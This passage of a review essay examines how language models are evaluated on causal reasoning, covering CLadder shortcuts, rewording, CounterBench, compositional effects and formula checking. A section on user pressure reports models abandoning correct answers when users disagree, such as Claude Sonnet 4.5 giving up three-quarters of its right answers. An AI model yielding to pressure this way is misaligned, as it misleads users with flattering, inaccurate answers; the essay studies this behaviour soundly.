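The structured form has the model list the arrows, write the intervention with the do-operator and answer in a fixed format. It nearly halved the accuracy gap between the original and reworded items, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the originals. A remedy for sensitivity to wording should raise accuracy on the reworded items without lowering it on the originals. Only Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B improved on both. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 68.0% with the original names and from 52.6% to 59.2% with placeholders. Mistral-7B's rose from 59.6% to 61.2% with the original names and from 54.0% to 57.0% with placeholders.

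CausalCoT appears to have done very badly, but the test may have been unfair. Yu and Zhou limited replies to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and many models may have reached the limit before answering "yes" or "no". With the original names, roughly 60% of the replies that contained an answer were correct, close to the score for one-word answers.

The average gap fell further, to 1.4 points, when Yu and Zhou put five solved items in front of each question, always with their original names. For three of the models, accuracy on the original items fell by 6 to 11 points. Qwen2.5-14B, however, got 72.2% of the renamed items right after seeing the examples, compared with 64.0% of the original items without them. That score would be hard to reach if most of the renamed items were unanswerable. The examples may have taught the model a method, or only shown it which two numbers to compare.

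Chen and colleagues compared similar prompts in 2024, on 28 models and 21 types of causal task. Including examples with step-by-step solutions raised average accuracy for 24 of the models, while adding only the sentence "let's think step by step" raised it for 7. Telling the model that it was a helpful assistant for the task beat the plain prompt on 11 of the 21 types of task, about what we would expect if it made no difference. However, a prompt can raise accuracy without making answers more stable under rewording.

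### Pressure from the user

Chen and colleagues also made an early attempt to measure the effect of pressure on causal answers. They asked a question, then asked it again with the model's first answer attached. One version of the repeated question told the model to ignore its first answer, and the other told it that the answer was wrong, even when it was right. They defined robustness as 1 minus the share of answers that changed.

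The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. Six models went from right to wrong on more than 15% of questions, averaged over all task types. Only Claude 2 went from wrong to right that often, and only when told its answer was wrong. Models whose training included human feedback on their replies changed their answers more often than other models did.

Results on these measures are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a model can be robust by being consistently wrong, and Chen and colleagues found high robustness alongside very low accuracy on some of the hardest tasks. Second, a model that starts with more right answers has more of them to lose. If a model is right 80% of the time and reverses a random quarter of its yes-or-no answers, 20% of all its answers change from right to wrong and only 5% change from wrong to right, even though it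 is equally likely to reverse a right answer or a wrong one.

We can avoid the second problem by calculating each rate as a share of the answers that could have changed in that direction. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, do this. Their benchmark has 5,147 cases, each consisting of a short story and a causal claim. Students wrote about 920 of the first cases, language models expanded the collection, and reviewers removed duplicates and weak cases. Some cases come in two versions, one neutral and one with pressure from a user. The results for 304 such cases, all at the level of intervention, were:

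| Model | Right at first | Right under pressure | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly every case correctly until someone disagreed with it, and then changed three-quarters of its correct answers. Under pressure, GPT-3.5 went from the worst score to the best, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from first to third. A model's score on a neutral test is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with a user who argues.

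In the column of corrected answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 100%, but it had only about ten wrong answers to correct. A model that reversed every yes-or-no answer would also score 100%, without using any judgement. The correction rate is therefore a sign of judgement only to the extent that it exceeds the rate of abandoned right answers, as it does by a wide margin for GPT-5.2. By contrast, Claude Haiku 3.5 kept almost all of its wrong answers and abandoned most of its right ones. This may be because the pressure pushed it towards one particular answer, whatever it had said before.

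*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compared how often eight models gave in to users on subjects other than causal reasoning. The type of task explained far more of the variation than the model family did, and the user's tactics explained almost none. Models held on to well-established facts but gave in more often as the user's claim became harder to check. If the same is true of causal questions, we should expect models to give in more often on items that need a long calculation than on items that need a single comparison.

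Different kinds of pressure may still work differently inside a model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" act through different components. Yes-or-no questions make the two hard to separate, because telling a model that "no" is wrong also tells it that the user favours "yes". An evaluator who asked for the size of an effect could express doubt without suggesting another answer.

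### Accepting an association as proof

Geng and colleagues also measured how often models mistake an association for an effect when nobody is pressing them. They used 1,360 cases in which an association makes a causal claim tempting but the evidence doesn't support it. The models accepted the claim in this share of cases:

| Model | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
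| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1.5% |

A model could get a perfect score of 0% on this test by rejecting every causal claim. Geng and colleagues therefore used a separate set of 100 cases that included valid claims, such as conclusions from randomised trials. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims in that set but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. In one case, it denied that striking a match had caused it to light, because oxygen was also necessary. GPT-5.2 rejected all the invalid claims and accepted 90% of the valid ones.

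In another 1,000 cases, five models named the flaw in the reasoning between 77% and 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they also gave a final answer that didn't reflect the flaw they had named. For example, GPT-4o was told that richer countries both eat more chocolate and fund more research. Its response acknowledged wealth as a common cause, but still concluded that there was weak support for a positive relationship between chocolate and Nobel prizes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this kind of error in 55% of these cases, although it had accepted only 1.5% of the tempting claims in the larger set. Neither figure can serve as a general rate of confusing association with causation, because the results depend too much on the choice of cases and the scoring method.

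The answer key also adds uncertainty. These cases are stories that lack the complete graph and probabilities of a CLadder item, so people have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Geng and colleagues report 94% agreement on the correct answers after their final review. Error rates of 1.5% or 3.7% are smaller than the remaining 6% disagreement.

In one case, the claim is that the German government caused the hyperinflation of the 1920s by creating money to cover its deficits. All six models agreed, but their answers are wrong according to the answer key because the story doesn't compare this policy with any alternative. Many economic historians would also agree with the claim. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history, so some of these shared errors may be disagreements about how much evidence a historical explanation needs.

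## Whether answers depend on the graph

A model can give the same answer to every rewording of an item and still ignore the graph. We can detect such a model by reversing one arrow in the blood pressure example, which changes the effect from −2.0 points to +1.2 while the data stay the same. Before and after the reversal, we could ask whether more people would have heart attacks if everyone took the drug than if no one did. The table below shows how four shortcuts would do on this pair of questions.

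| Method | Blood pressure → drug | Drug → blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Use the graph (correct) | No | Yes |
| Always answer "no" | No | No |
| Recall that heart drugs usually work | No | No |
| Compare people with the same blood pressure | No | No |
| Compare the overall rates | Yes | Yes |

Each of the four shortcuts gives the right answer on one version and the wrong answer on the other. Three of them would get full marks on a test with only the first version. One of those three is to adjust for every variable in the question, which can look like careful causal reasoning.

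A model could also learn to switch its answer whenever the text changes, so some pairs should contain a change that doesn't affect the correct answer, such as an extra arrow from the drug to a harmless rash.

### Scores with and without the graph

A cruder test is to delete the graph, as Clarke and colleagues did in 2026. They used CLadder's generator to make 9,866 new items, so that models could not have memorised the answers. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of the new items correctly, and 99.6% of those about the ATE.

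They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many small decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs were surface features of each item: the length of the text, the first, second and last probabilities, which of these was larger, and whether words such as "increase" or "not" appeared. None of these features describes the graph. The forest still answered 86.8% of all items and 96.8% of the ATE items correctly.

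The correct answer to an item is strictly undetermined without the list of arrows and the instruction to imagine a self-contained world. Yet when Clarke and colleagues deleted one or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Deleting the first probability, the second or all of them reduced accuracy more. But accuracy stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above the 50% that Clarke and colleagues expected from a model that can't calculate the answer.

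They also deleted single words from questions about the overall probability of an outcome and asked GPT-5.2 each version 100 times. The model always got one item right, but was almost always wrong after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical item, it was right only 8% of the time, but removing any of several unimportant words raised this to almost 100%. This brittleness may mostly affect immediate answers, because GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on this type of question without reasoning and 99.1% with it.

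### Regularities in the generator

In many ATE items, the first two probabilities are the outcome's rates with and without the treatment, which is why comparing them and checking for "increase" or "decrease" works so well. Some items contain up to seven probabilities, but comparing the first two still almost always gives the answer.

In the firing item, for example, the manager's signature raises the employee's chance of being fired by 38 percentage points in one group and 35 in the other. Comparing the rates within either group gives the right sign, so a model can skip the weighted average. This shortcut fails only when the effect in the group used has the opposite sign to the overall effect.

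Clarke and colleagues found three more regularities in the generator's code:

- **Fixed directions.** Within each difficulty setting, the effects in a story usually point the same way, so recognising the story is often enough to predict the answer.
- **Effects that are always zero.** In the graph X → V ← Y, X has no effect on Y whatever the probabilities are. The answer to an ATE question about this graph never depends on the numbers.
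- **Answers set by the wording.** In collider-bias items, the answer is always "no" if the question is whether X affects Y, and always "yes" if it is whether X does not affect Y. The item also states a correlation, which the program never uses to set the answer.

A good causal reasoner would give the same answers in the last two cases. Filtering on a collider creates a correlation without any causal effect, so the item should test whether a model ignores the stated correlation. But the generator never produces a collider-bias item with a different answer, so we can't distinguish a model that reasons correctly about colliders from one that has learned to give the same answer to every such item.

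Models can learn these patterns quickly. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably not seen CLadder, and these initially scored between 52% and 64% on the new items. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 solved items and above 94% after training on 16,000. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. Clarke and colleagues consider this a sign of superficial learning, since they would expect models of such different sizes to learn at different rates.

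Companies may have trained their models on CLadder items without intending to. The benchmark has been public since 2023, and people have copied it into many other collections. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produced CLadder-style text without being asked. But most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check.

### From a high score to causal reasoning

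People who cite high CLadder scores as evidence of causal reasoning rely on an argument like this:

1. The model answers nearly all the items correctly.
2. A model can do that only by using the graph and the right formula.
3. Therefore, the model uses the graph and the right formula on these items.
4. A model that does so on these items will also do so on other questions about interventions.
5. Therefore, the model can reason about interventions.

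The first premise is true of the best models, but the second is false, or at least far too strong, given how well the random forest did. The third step therefore lacks support, although it could still be true. The fourth is a separate claim that we can test only with other questions.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, give a more general reason to doubt the third step. They argue that language models repeat causal knowledge from their training text. For example, a scientist could learn how altitude affects temperature by measuring temperature at different heights, while a language model could learn it from an encyclopedia article.

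Observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions without added causal assumptions, according to the causal hierarchy theorem. Zečević and colleagues point out that text can state these assumptions, which they call a "loop hole". They describe this using a meta structural causal model, whose variables are causal facts about another system. A language model trained on text from such a source can learn which causal statements go together and answer correctly without learning the mechanism. They offer this as a conjecture, and concluded from their tests that the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal statements in this way.

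The objection is most convincing for familiar facts. It doesn't explain how a model could correctly calculate the effect of "lkjh" on "cdre" from new numbers, because no text contains that fact. The model might be repeating a method it has read about, but a student who applies the adjustment formula from a textbook does the same.

Zečević and colleagues also accept that a model can count as causal for a particular question if it has the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from. It is more useful to test whether a model can ignore a familiar fact when an intervention makes it irrelevant.

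### Do the models use the shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the best models most likely use patterns they learned from CLadder data. They show convincingly that a high score isn't good evidence of causal reasoning, but their case that the models use these patterns is weaker.

If nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome, the ATE equals the naive difference, and comparing two probabilities is the correct method. A model that reasons perfectly would also compare them, so we learn little about a model from an item that a shortcut can solve. A model can also do well on these items without having seen CLadder. OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the four models that probably had not seen it, scored 97.3% on ATE items before any extra training.

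The results by type of item also don't fit the shortcut explanation well:

| Type of item | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Back-door adjustment | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

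Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 did little better than guessing on the collider-bias items, which should be the easiest of all if it had learned the generator's patterns, since the wording alone gives the answer. Even with reasoning, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% of them right. GPT-5.5 did best relative to the forest on counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the forest's features are useless. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's scores a great deal on several types of item, which we would expect if it was calculating the answers, but not if it was just comparing two numbers, which shouldn't take much reasoning. The models may still have learned subtler patterns that the forest missed.

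On items about the effect on the treated, three models with reasoning scored between 88.3% and 88.6%. This may mean that about a tenth of these items are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, but someone would have to check them.

Deleting the graph may also have done so little harm because models can often infer it from the probabilities in the text, which the generator states for each variable given its parents. In the alarm item, the text gives the probability of the wife setting the alarm for each choice the husband makes, and the probability of the alarm ringing for each combination of what the two do. Even without the list of arrows, a reader would infer that the husband affects the wife and that both affect the alarm.

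When numbers are missing, 50% is the wrong baseline. Suppose an item compares two probabilities, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and we can see only one of them. If it is 80%, the other is probably lower. Guessing this way would be right 75% of the time. Even if all the numbers are removed, a model can use general knowledge about the story, and the collider-bias items can be answered without numbers anyway. It is reasonable for a model that must answer "yes" or "no" to use whatever clues remain, although it would be better if it could abstain.

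Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, used a more direct method to test whether models rely on shortcuts. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) They trained simple classifiers on 19 benchmarks, including CLadder, mostly using counts of words and pairs of words. Then they compared how language models scored on items the classifiers got right and on items the classifiers got wrong. A model that relies on the same cues should do better on the first group. Some models did on some benchmarks, but the pattern was inconsistent, and Pacchiardi and colleagues called their findings inconclusive.

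Clarke and colleagues report that CLadder was among the benchmarks least vulnerable to shortcuts in that study. But a classifier that counts words can't compare 81% with 43%, so it would have missed the main shortcut in the ATE items. A benchmark can therefore appear resistant to shortcuts because the tests didn't cover the relevant ones.

We can make a rough comparison of the same kind from the published scores. The random forest got about 38 of the 1,200 ATE items wrong, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning got about 5 wrong, so GPT-5.5 must have answered at least 33 of the forest's 38 failures correctly. If the two-number shortcut gives the wrong answer on those items, this would be good evidence that GPT-5.5 used the graph. But the forest may have failed on them because their two probabilities are very similar, and a random forest compares such numbers imprecisely. An evaluator could find out which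 by reporting a separate score for the items on which the shortcut fails.

### CounterBench and the room to answer

Clarke and colleagues also tested whether success on CLadder carries over to another benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). *CounterBench* has 1,200 yes-or-no questions about invented words such as "Ziklo". Each question describes five to nine events that follow fixed rules, with no probabilities.

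In one item, Nuv causes Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog. Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb. Zimb causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. Without Nuv, Druk would not occur, so Plog would, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. The correct answer is "yes", but a model that overlooks the word "absence" will answer "no".

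All the GPT models that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, where guessing would give 50%. They concluded that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But they asked for one-word answers, and Chen and colleagues had found that older models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning:

| Model | Plain question | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
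| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

Chen and colleagues designed CoIn, a prompt that has the model list the rules, infer what it can from any observations, apply the change, work forward one event at a time and check the result. The prompt also contains worked examples, which may help by showing the model how to read the questions. These scores show that the models could follow most of the chains when they had a procedure and room to carry it out.

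GPT-5.5's score of only 50.3% with reasoning switched on is harder to explain, since the model could work through the problem before giving its one-word answer. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 75.8% with CausalCoT. Perhaps GPT-5.5 interpreted the questions in a way that didn't match the answer key. It may also have given the same answer nearly every time, which would produce a score of about 50% because half the correct answers are "yes". GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five question types without special instructions. We would need to see GPT-5.5's individual answers to know.

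The answer key seems to be reliable. After studying practice examples and agreeing on how to interpret the questions, two PhD students who specialised in causal inference answered 200 random questions and matched the key 97.75% of the time on average. Their score shows that the key follows from the interpretation they agreed on, but a new reader might not guess that interpretation from the wording. CounterBench uses "causes" so strictly that "smoking causes cancer" would mean roughly that everyone who smokes gets cancer and no one else does, which isn't what it means in everyday English.

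At least one worked example in the CoIn prompt is also impossible. In it, Pexu causes Kraz, and Hwax occurs only when there is Pexu without Kraz. Hwax can never happen under these rules, but in the example someone observes it.

CounterBench has shortcuts too. Clarke and colleagues report that their random forest scored 79.1% on it, far above the language models. The same kind of forest got only 48.6% on the fixed-rule counterfactuals in CLadder, the items most similar to CounterBench, so it can't have learned to follow the rules. CounterBench also has no probabilities or ATE questions, so a low score on it is weak evidence of whether a model can calculate an average effect.

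### Changing the intervention or a number

Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, kept the graph fixed and changed which variable someone sets. For example, they told a model that altitude causes temperature and that someone had intervened on temperature, then asked whether altitude still changes the temperature. The correct answer is "no", because the intervention cuts the arrow from altitude to temperature. If someone intervenes on altitude instead, the answer is "yes".

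They gave credit only if the model had also described the relation correctly before the intervention. Otherwise, a model that denied every causal relation would get credit whenever an intervention made no difference.

With random letters as variable names, GPT-4-turbo scored at least 93% on every combination of graph and intervention. GPT-4 got everything right except on chains, where it scored between 78% and 96%. GPT-3.5 scored between 36% and 87%.

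A model could answer some of these questions correctly by repeating the arrows in the prompt, but only when the intervention leaves the relation intact. The GPT-4 models did about as well when the intervention cut the relation. GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse. In the fork with an intervention on one of the two effects, its score fell from 47% to 20%.

Kasetty and colleagues also used real causal pairs that models had probably memorised, such as altitude and temperature. A model that only repeats memorised facts should still say that altitude changes the temperature after someone has set the temperature. In the two-variable graph, GPT-4 answered all 15 such cases correctly, GPT-4o 14 and GPT-4-turbo 12. So some models in 2024 could already usually set aside a familiar fact when an intervention overrode it. But the graphs had at most three variables, and the questions involved no numbers. To answer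 them, a model needs to know which arrows an intervention removes, which is only the first step in calculating an ATE.

Xu and colleagues tested the calculation instead, by adding to CLadder items a sentence that changed one of the stated probabilities. Accuracy fell by about 20%, even for the best model in each of the three families they tested. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy less.

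The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so the drop could have several causes. Suppose a model gets 80% of the original items right and ignores the added sentence. If the new probability reverses the correct answer on a third of the items, its score will fall to 60%. A model that tried to use the new probability but made arithmetic mistakes could get the same score. To distinguish the two, we would need separate scores for the items whose correct answer changed and the items whose answer stayed the same. Even then, the test couldn't show whether a model uses the graph, because the graph never changes.

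### The same evidence for a different question

Two studies from July 2026 examined how models use evidence about causes. Kong and Li (2026) wrote 49 pairs of prompts for *Same Evidence, Different Target*. The prompts in each pair give the same evidence, word for word, but ask different causal questions.

In one pair of questions, researchers send reminder letters to randomly chosen households to encourage them to install smart meters. If the letters affect electricity use only through the meters, the researchers can work out the meters' effect in the same way as the effect on compliers. But the letters also contain tips on saving energy, which reduce electricity use even in homes that can't install a meter. This evidence counts against the assumption that the tips have no effect of their own. It is irrelevant to whether the letters also work by putting pressure on landlords to renovate.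 The correct label is therefore "challenges" for the question about tips and "wrong target" for the question about landlords. A model that responds only to whether the evidence is unfavorable will give both questions the same label.

Kong and Li used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict the correct label from each model's internal activity after it had read the prompt, rather than having the model write an answer. The classifier labelled both prompts correctly in 21 pairs for each of two models and in 18 for the third. When they instead used the option that one of the models, Qwen2.5, scored highest, both answers were correct in only 4 pairs. Choosing at random among the four labels would get about 3 pairs right.

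Qwen2.5's internal activity therefore contained information about whether the evidence fitted the question, but its preferred answer hardly reflected that information. In *Vernier*, Yu found something similar with renamed variables. The classifier failed on more than half of the pairs, and its success on the others doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it writes. We also don't know how these models would do if they could reason before answering, or how larger models would do.

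### When observations outweigh an experiment

The second study concerns prompts that contain both observational and experimental evidence. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained models from scratch on numerical records from invented worlds instead of English text. The models had 25.7 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model. In each of 50 test worlds, raising X increases Y, but a hidden common cause makes X and Y negatively correlated in observational data.

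A model saw four records from a world and then predicted Y for several values of do(X=x). Xun checked whether its predictions rose with X, as they should. The models in this comparison had the same training recipe except for the type of records in their prompts:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
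| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

With a hidden common cause, observations of X and Y don't identify the effect, so the first row doesn't really show a failure of reasoning. The best response would be to abstain, which these models could not do. In the second row, the models had experimental evidence but often followed the observations anyway.

Xun deleted the observations from the prompts of the model in the second row, without retraining it. The model then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. When Xun instead kept the observations and doubled the number of experimental records, the model got 4 of 8 right. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the model could already use the experimental records and that the observations stopped it from doing so.

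The records are noisy, so even a perfect method using a single set would get the direction wrong in 26% of worlds. Xun reduced this to 9% by averaging predictions over eight sets. The 4 wrong directions in the last row are therefore no more than we would expect from noise, but the 19 in the second row are far more. The pattern also appeared in models with 0.93 billion parameters, which got the direction wrong in 31.8% of worlds with mixed records and 6% with experimental records alone.

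When Xun raised the share of experimental data in training from none to all, models that saw only observations in their prompts predicted larger effects but were no more likely to get the direction right.

Large language models may behave differently, since they were trained on a lot of text about why trials are more reliable than records. We could test this by giving a model the blood pressure table and the results of a large randomised trial in the same population, where the heart attack rate was 2.5% with the drug and 4.5% without it. The trial is enough to answer the question about the ATE. If the model answers correctly from the trial alone but changes its answer when we add the table, the observational data are overriding the trial results.

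## Whether separate answers fit together and derivations are valid

The effects in a causal graph constrain one another, so a model that works from the graph should give consistent answers. If the model also writes out a derivation, its formulas should follow from the graph. Both checks can expose a model that got a single answer right by using a shortcut.

### Effects along a chain

Suppose a clinic's reminder (X) affects whether patients take a pill (M), which affects whether they recover (Y). The graph is X → M → Y, and no two variables share an unobserved cause. If 80% of patients take the pill with a reminder and 20% without one, the reminder's ATE on taking the pill is 0.6. If 70% recover with the pill and 20% without it, the pill's ATE on recovery is 0.5.

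Let a₁ and a₀ be the shares of patients who take the pill with and without a reminder, and b₁ and b₀ the recovery rates with and without the pill. The reminder affects recovery only through the pill, so

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = a₁b₁ + (1 − a₁)b₀ = b₀ + a₁(b₁ − b₀)

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = a₀b₁ + (1 − a₀)b₀ = b₀ + a₀(b₁ − b₀)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

ATE of X on Y = (a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

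The ATE of the reminder on recovery is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. We get the same result by subtracting the recovery rate if no one gets a reminder, 30%, from the rate if everyone does, 60%. The front-door example worked the same way. Smoking raised the share of people with tar by 80 points and tar raised the cancer rate by 10 points, so smoking raised the cancer rate by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points.

The rule fails if there is also a direct arrow from X to Y. Suppose the reminder also reassures patients, which raises their chance of recovery by 10 percentage points whether or not they take the pill. Then 70% recover if everyone gets a reminder and 30% recover if no one does. The ATE is therefore 0.4, but the product is still 0.3.

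In that case we could add the missing 0.1. Now suppose the reminder tells patients to take the pill with food, which raises recovery from 70% to 90% among those who take it and does nothing for those who don't. The ATE is then 0.46. The natural indirect effect is 0.3, the natural direct effect is 0.04, and the other 0.12 comes from the interaction between the reminder and the pill.

### Comparing the parts with the whole

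*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) turned this rule into a test. The rule also applies to larger graphs in which every path from X to Y passes through a single variable, called a cutpoint. The effect of X on Y equals the effect of X on the cutpoint multiplied by the effect of the cutpoint on Y.

The paper states the rule for the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the share of cases where Y would happen with X and would not happen without it. This is a counterfactual quantity, but it equals the ATE if X never prevents Y in anyone. For the ATE itself, the paper uses linear models. In one example, every arrow has a strength of 1.5 and the two effects are 4.5 each, which multiply to a whole effect of 20.25. An extra arrow that creates a route around the cutpoint adds 3.375.

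The story for language models is about eight guests at a party. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least 7 candies, and Ara is happy if he gets at least 7 or if Xinyu is happy. Similar rules link the other guests, ending with Yasmin. Every path from Xinyu to Yasmin passes through Celine and then Daphne, so these two are the cutpoints.

Maasch and colleagues calculate the size of an effect from a model's answers instead of asking the model for it. They draw 1,000 random distributions of candies and ask whether Yasmin is happy, first with the candies as they are and then with Xinyu's happiness set from outside. From the answers, they calculate how often Yasmin's happiness depends on Xinyu's. They do the same for the other pairs, such as Xinyu and Celine. This gives four estimates of Xinyu's effect on Yasmin. One comes directly from the answers about that pair, and the other three come from multiplying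 the effects along the paths through Celine, through Daphne and through both.

They compare each product with the true effect and with the model's own direct estimate, which gives four classes of reasoner. In the reminder example, where the true effect is 0.3, the classes would look like this:

| Product of the two steps | Estimate for the whole chain | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Valid and consistent |
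| 0.3 | 0.2 | Valid but inconsistent |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Invalid but consistent |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Invalid and inconsistent |

An evaluator can check whether a model's answers are consistent without knowing the true effects. But because the product of zero effects is also zero, a model whose answers imply that every effect is zero would pass this check even if the true effects were not zero.

### Longer paths and larger errors

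Maasch and colleagues tested seven models: Phi-3-Mini, Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 trained for mathematics, GPT-4o and o1. They repeated the questions for each pair of guests to get 1,000 estimates, and counted an effect as correct if at least 90% of the estimates were within 10% of the true value.

Only o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, was both valid and consistent. For every other model, none of the 1,000 direct estimates of Xinyu's effect on Yasmin was close enough to count as accurate. GPT-4o nearly qualified as valid but inconsistent when the prompt included two worked examples. On average, more than 95% of its products were accurate, so it could handle the separate parts of the graph but not the whole path.

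The written answers contain several kinds of mistake. Llama 2 wrote that Celine was unhappy because she wanted at least 7 candies "but got only 10". Llama 3.1 checked whether Celine had enough candies to make Daphne happy, but stopped before accounting for Xinyu's 10 candies, which would make Celine happy anyway. GPT-4o sometimes left out one of the guests who affect another guest.

For most models, the average error rose steadily with the number of steps and the number of mediators between cause and effect. The exceptions were o1 and GPT-4o with worked examples, although GPT-4o still had a much larger error with six mediators than with three. Maasch and colleagues suggest that mistakes accumulate along the path.

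The error measure probably exaggerates this trend. It divides each error by the true effect, which is smaller on longer paths because each step multiplies it by a number below 1. Suppose each guest has a 30% chance of getting enough candies. Celine's effect on Daphne is then 0.7, but Xinyu's effect on Yasmin is only about 0.08, because it requires all seven other guests to have too few. An error of 0.02 would be 3% of the first effect and 24% of the second. However, this can't explain GPT-4o's result, because its accurate products and inaccurate direct estimates were compared with the same true value.

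Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on this test. The project page lists only the original findings and a recommendation to try larger graphs on newer reasoning models. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues still cited the finding that only o1 held up as problems became more complex, which they consider consistent with their own evidence that apparent causal competence is fragile. But o1 is also the model in the study that most resembles current ones, so its success could equally mean that later models would pass. The experiment used one graph and one type of story, and Maasch and colleagues intended it as a demonstration of the method.

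A harder version could add an arrow that bypasses the cutpoints. A model that had only learned to multiply would then give the wrong answer. Maasch and colleagues released a program that generates new tasks. Users can choose the graph's size and how densely it is connected, but the graphs always contain cutpoints.

### Checking a formula against the graph

Evaluators usually check a model's formula by comparing it with the one in the answer key. A correct formula can fail this check because the same quantity can be written in many ways. In the blood pressure graph, P(Y | do(X), Z) equals P(Y | X, Z), since Z blocks the only back-door path. A program that compares formulas character by character would mark one of these wrong if the answer key had the other.

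*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a program for recognising such cases. It starts with one expression and applies every rule of do-calculus and probability that the graph allows. It repeats this on each result until it reaches the other expression or a step limit. Every rule preserves the value of the expression, so a match proves that the two are equal in any model with that graph.

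He and colleagues used it on formulas that four small models wrote for CLadder items. The table shows the share of formulas accepted by each method:

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

DoVerifier recovered 86% of the Mistral formulas that exact matching had rejected (36 of 42 percentage points), but only about 17% of those from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose formulas usually matched the key already. GPT-4o was an unreliable judge. It accepted only 66% of Llama's formulas even though 88% matched the key exactly, so it must have rejected many of those matches.

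Most of the recovered answers had a do-operator where the answer key had an ordinary observation, as in the blood pressure example. These answers are correct, but a model that writes P(Y | do(X), Z) may only have restated the question in symbols. Calculating the effect from records still requires showing that the do-operator can be replaced with an ordinary observation, and here DoVerifier did that step. This shows that a valid derivation exists, but not that the model could produce one.

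A check can also miss a mistake if the graph it uses is wrong. In the study by He and colleagues, the models supplied a graph along with each formula. Suppose a question asks how common heart attacks are among people who take the drug, and a model mistakenly writes P(Y | do(X)) instead of P(Y | X). If the model also leaves blood pressure out of its graph, the two expressions become equal, and a check against that graph would accept the mistake. Checking against the true graph would catch it.

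A failed match is weaker evidence than a successful one because the search may stop too early and because He and colleagues define their expressions as single conditional probabilities, which excludes the adjustment formula, a sum of products. They tested the program on more than 10,000 pairs of expressions and report perfect results, but they built every pair so that one expression followed from the other. The test therefore shows that the program finds derivations, but only the rules themselves give assurance that it doesn't accept false ones.

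DoVerifier can also give a model feedback, for example by warning that it has conditioned on a mediator. After one round of feedback, the share of accepted formulas rose from 73% to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84% to 87% for Gemma. He and colleagues acknowledge that asking again without feedback might have produced some of the improvement. DoVerifier should be more useful on graphs larger than CLadder's, where each quantity has more equivalent expressions.

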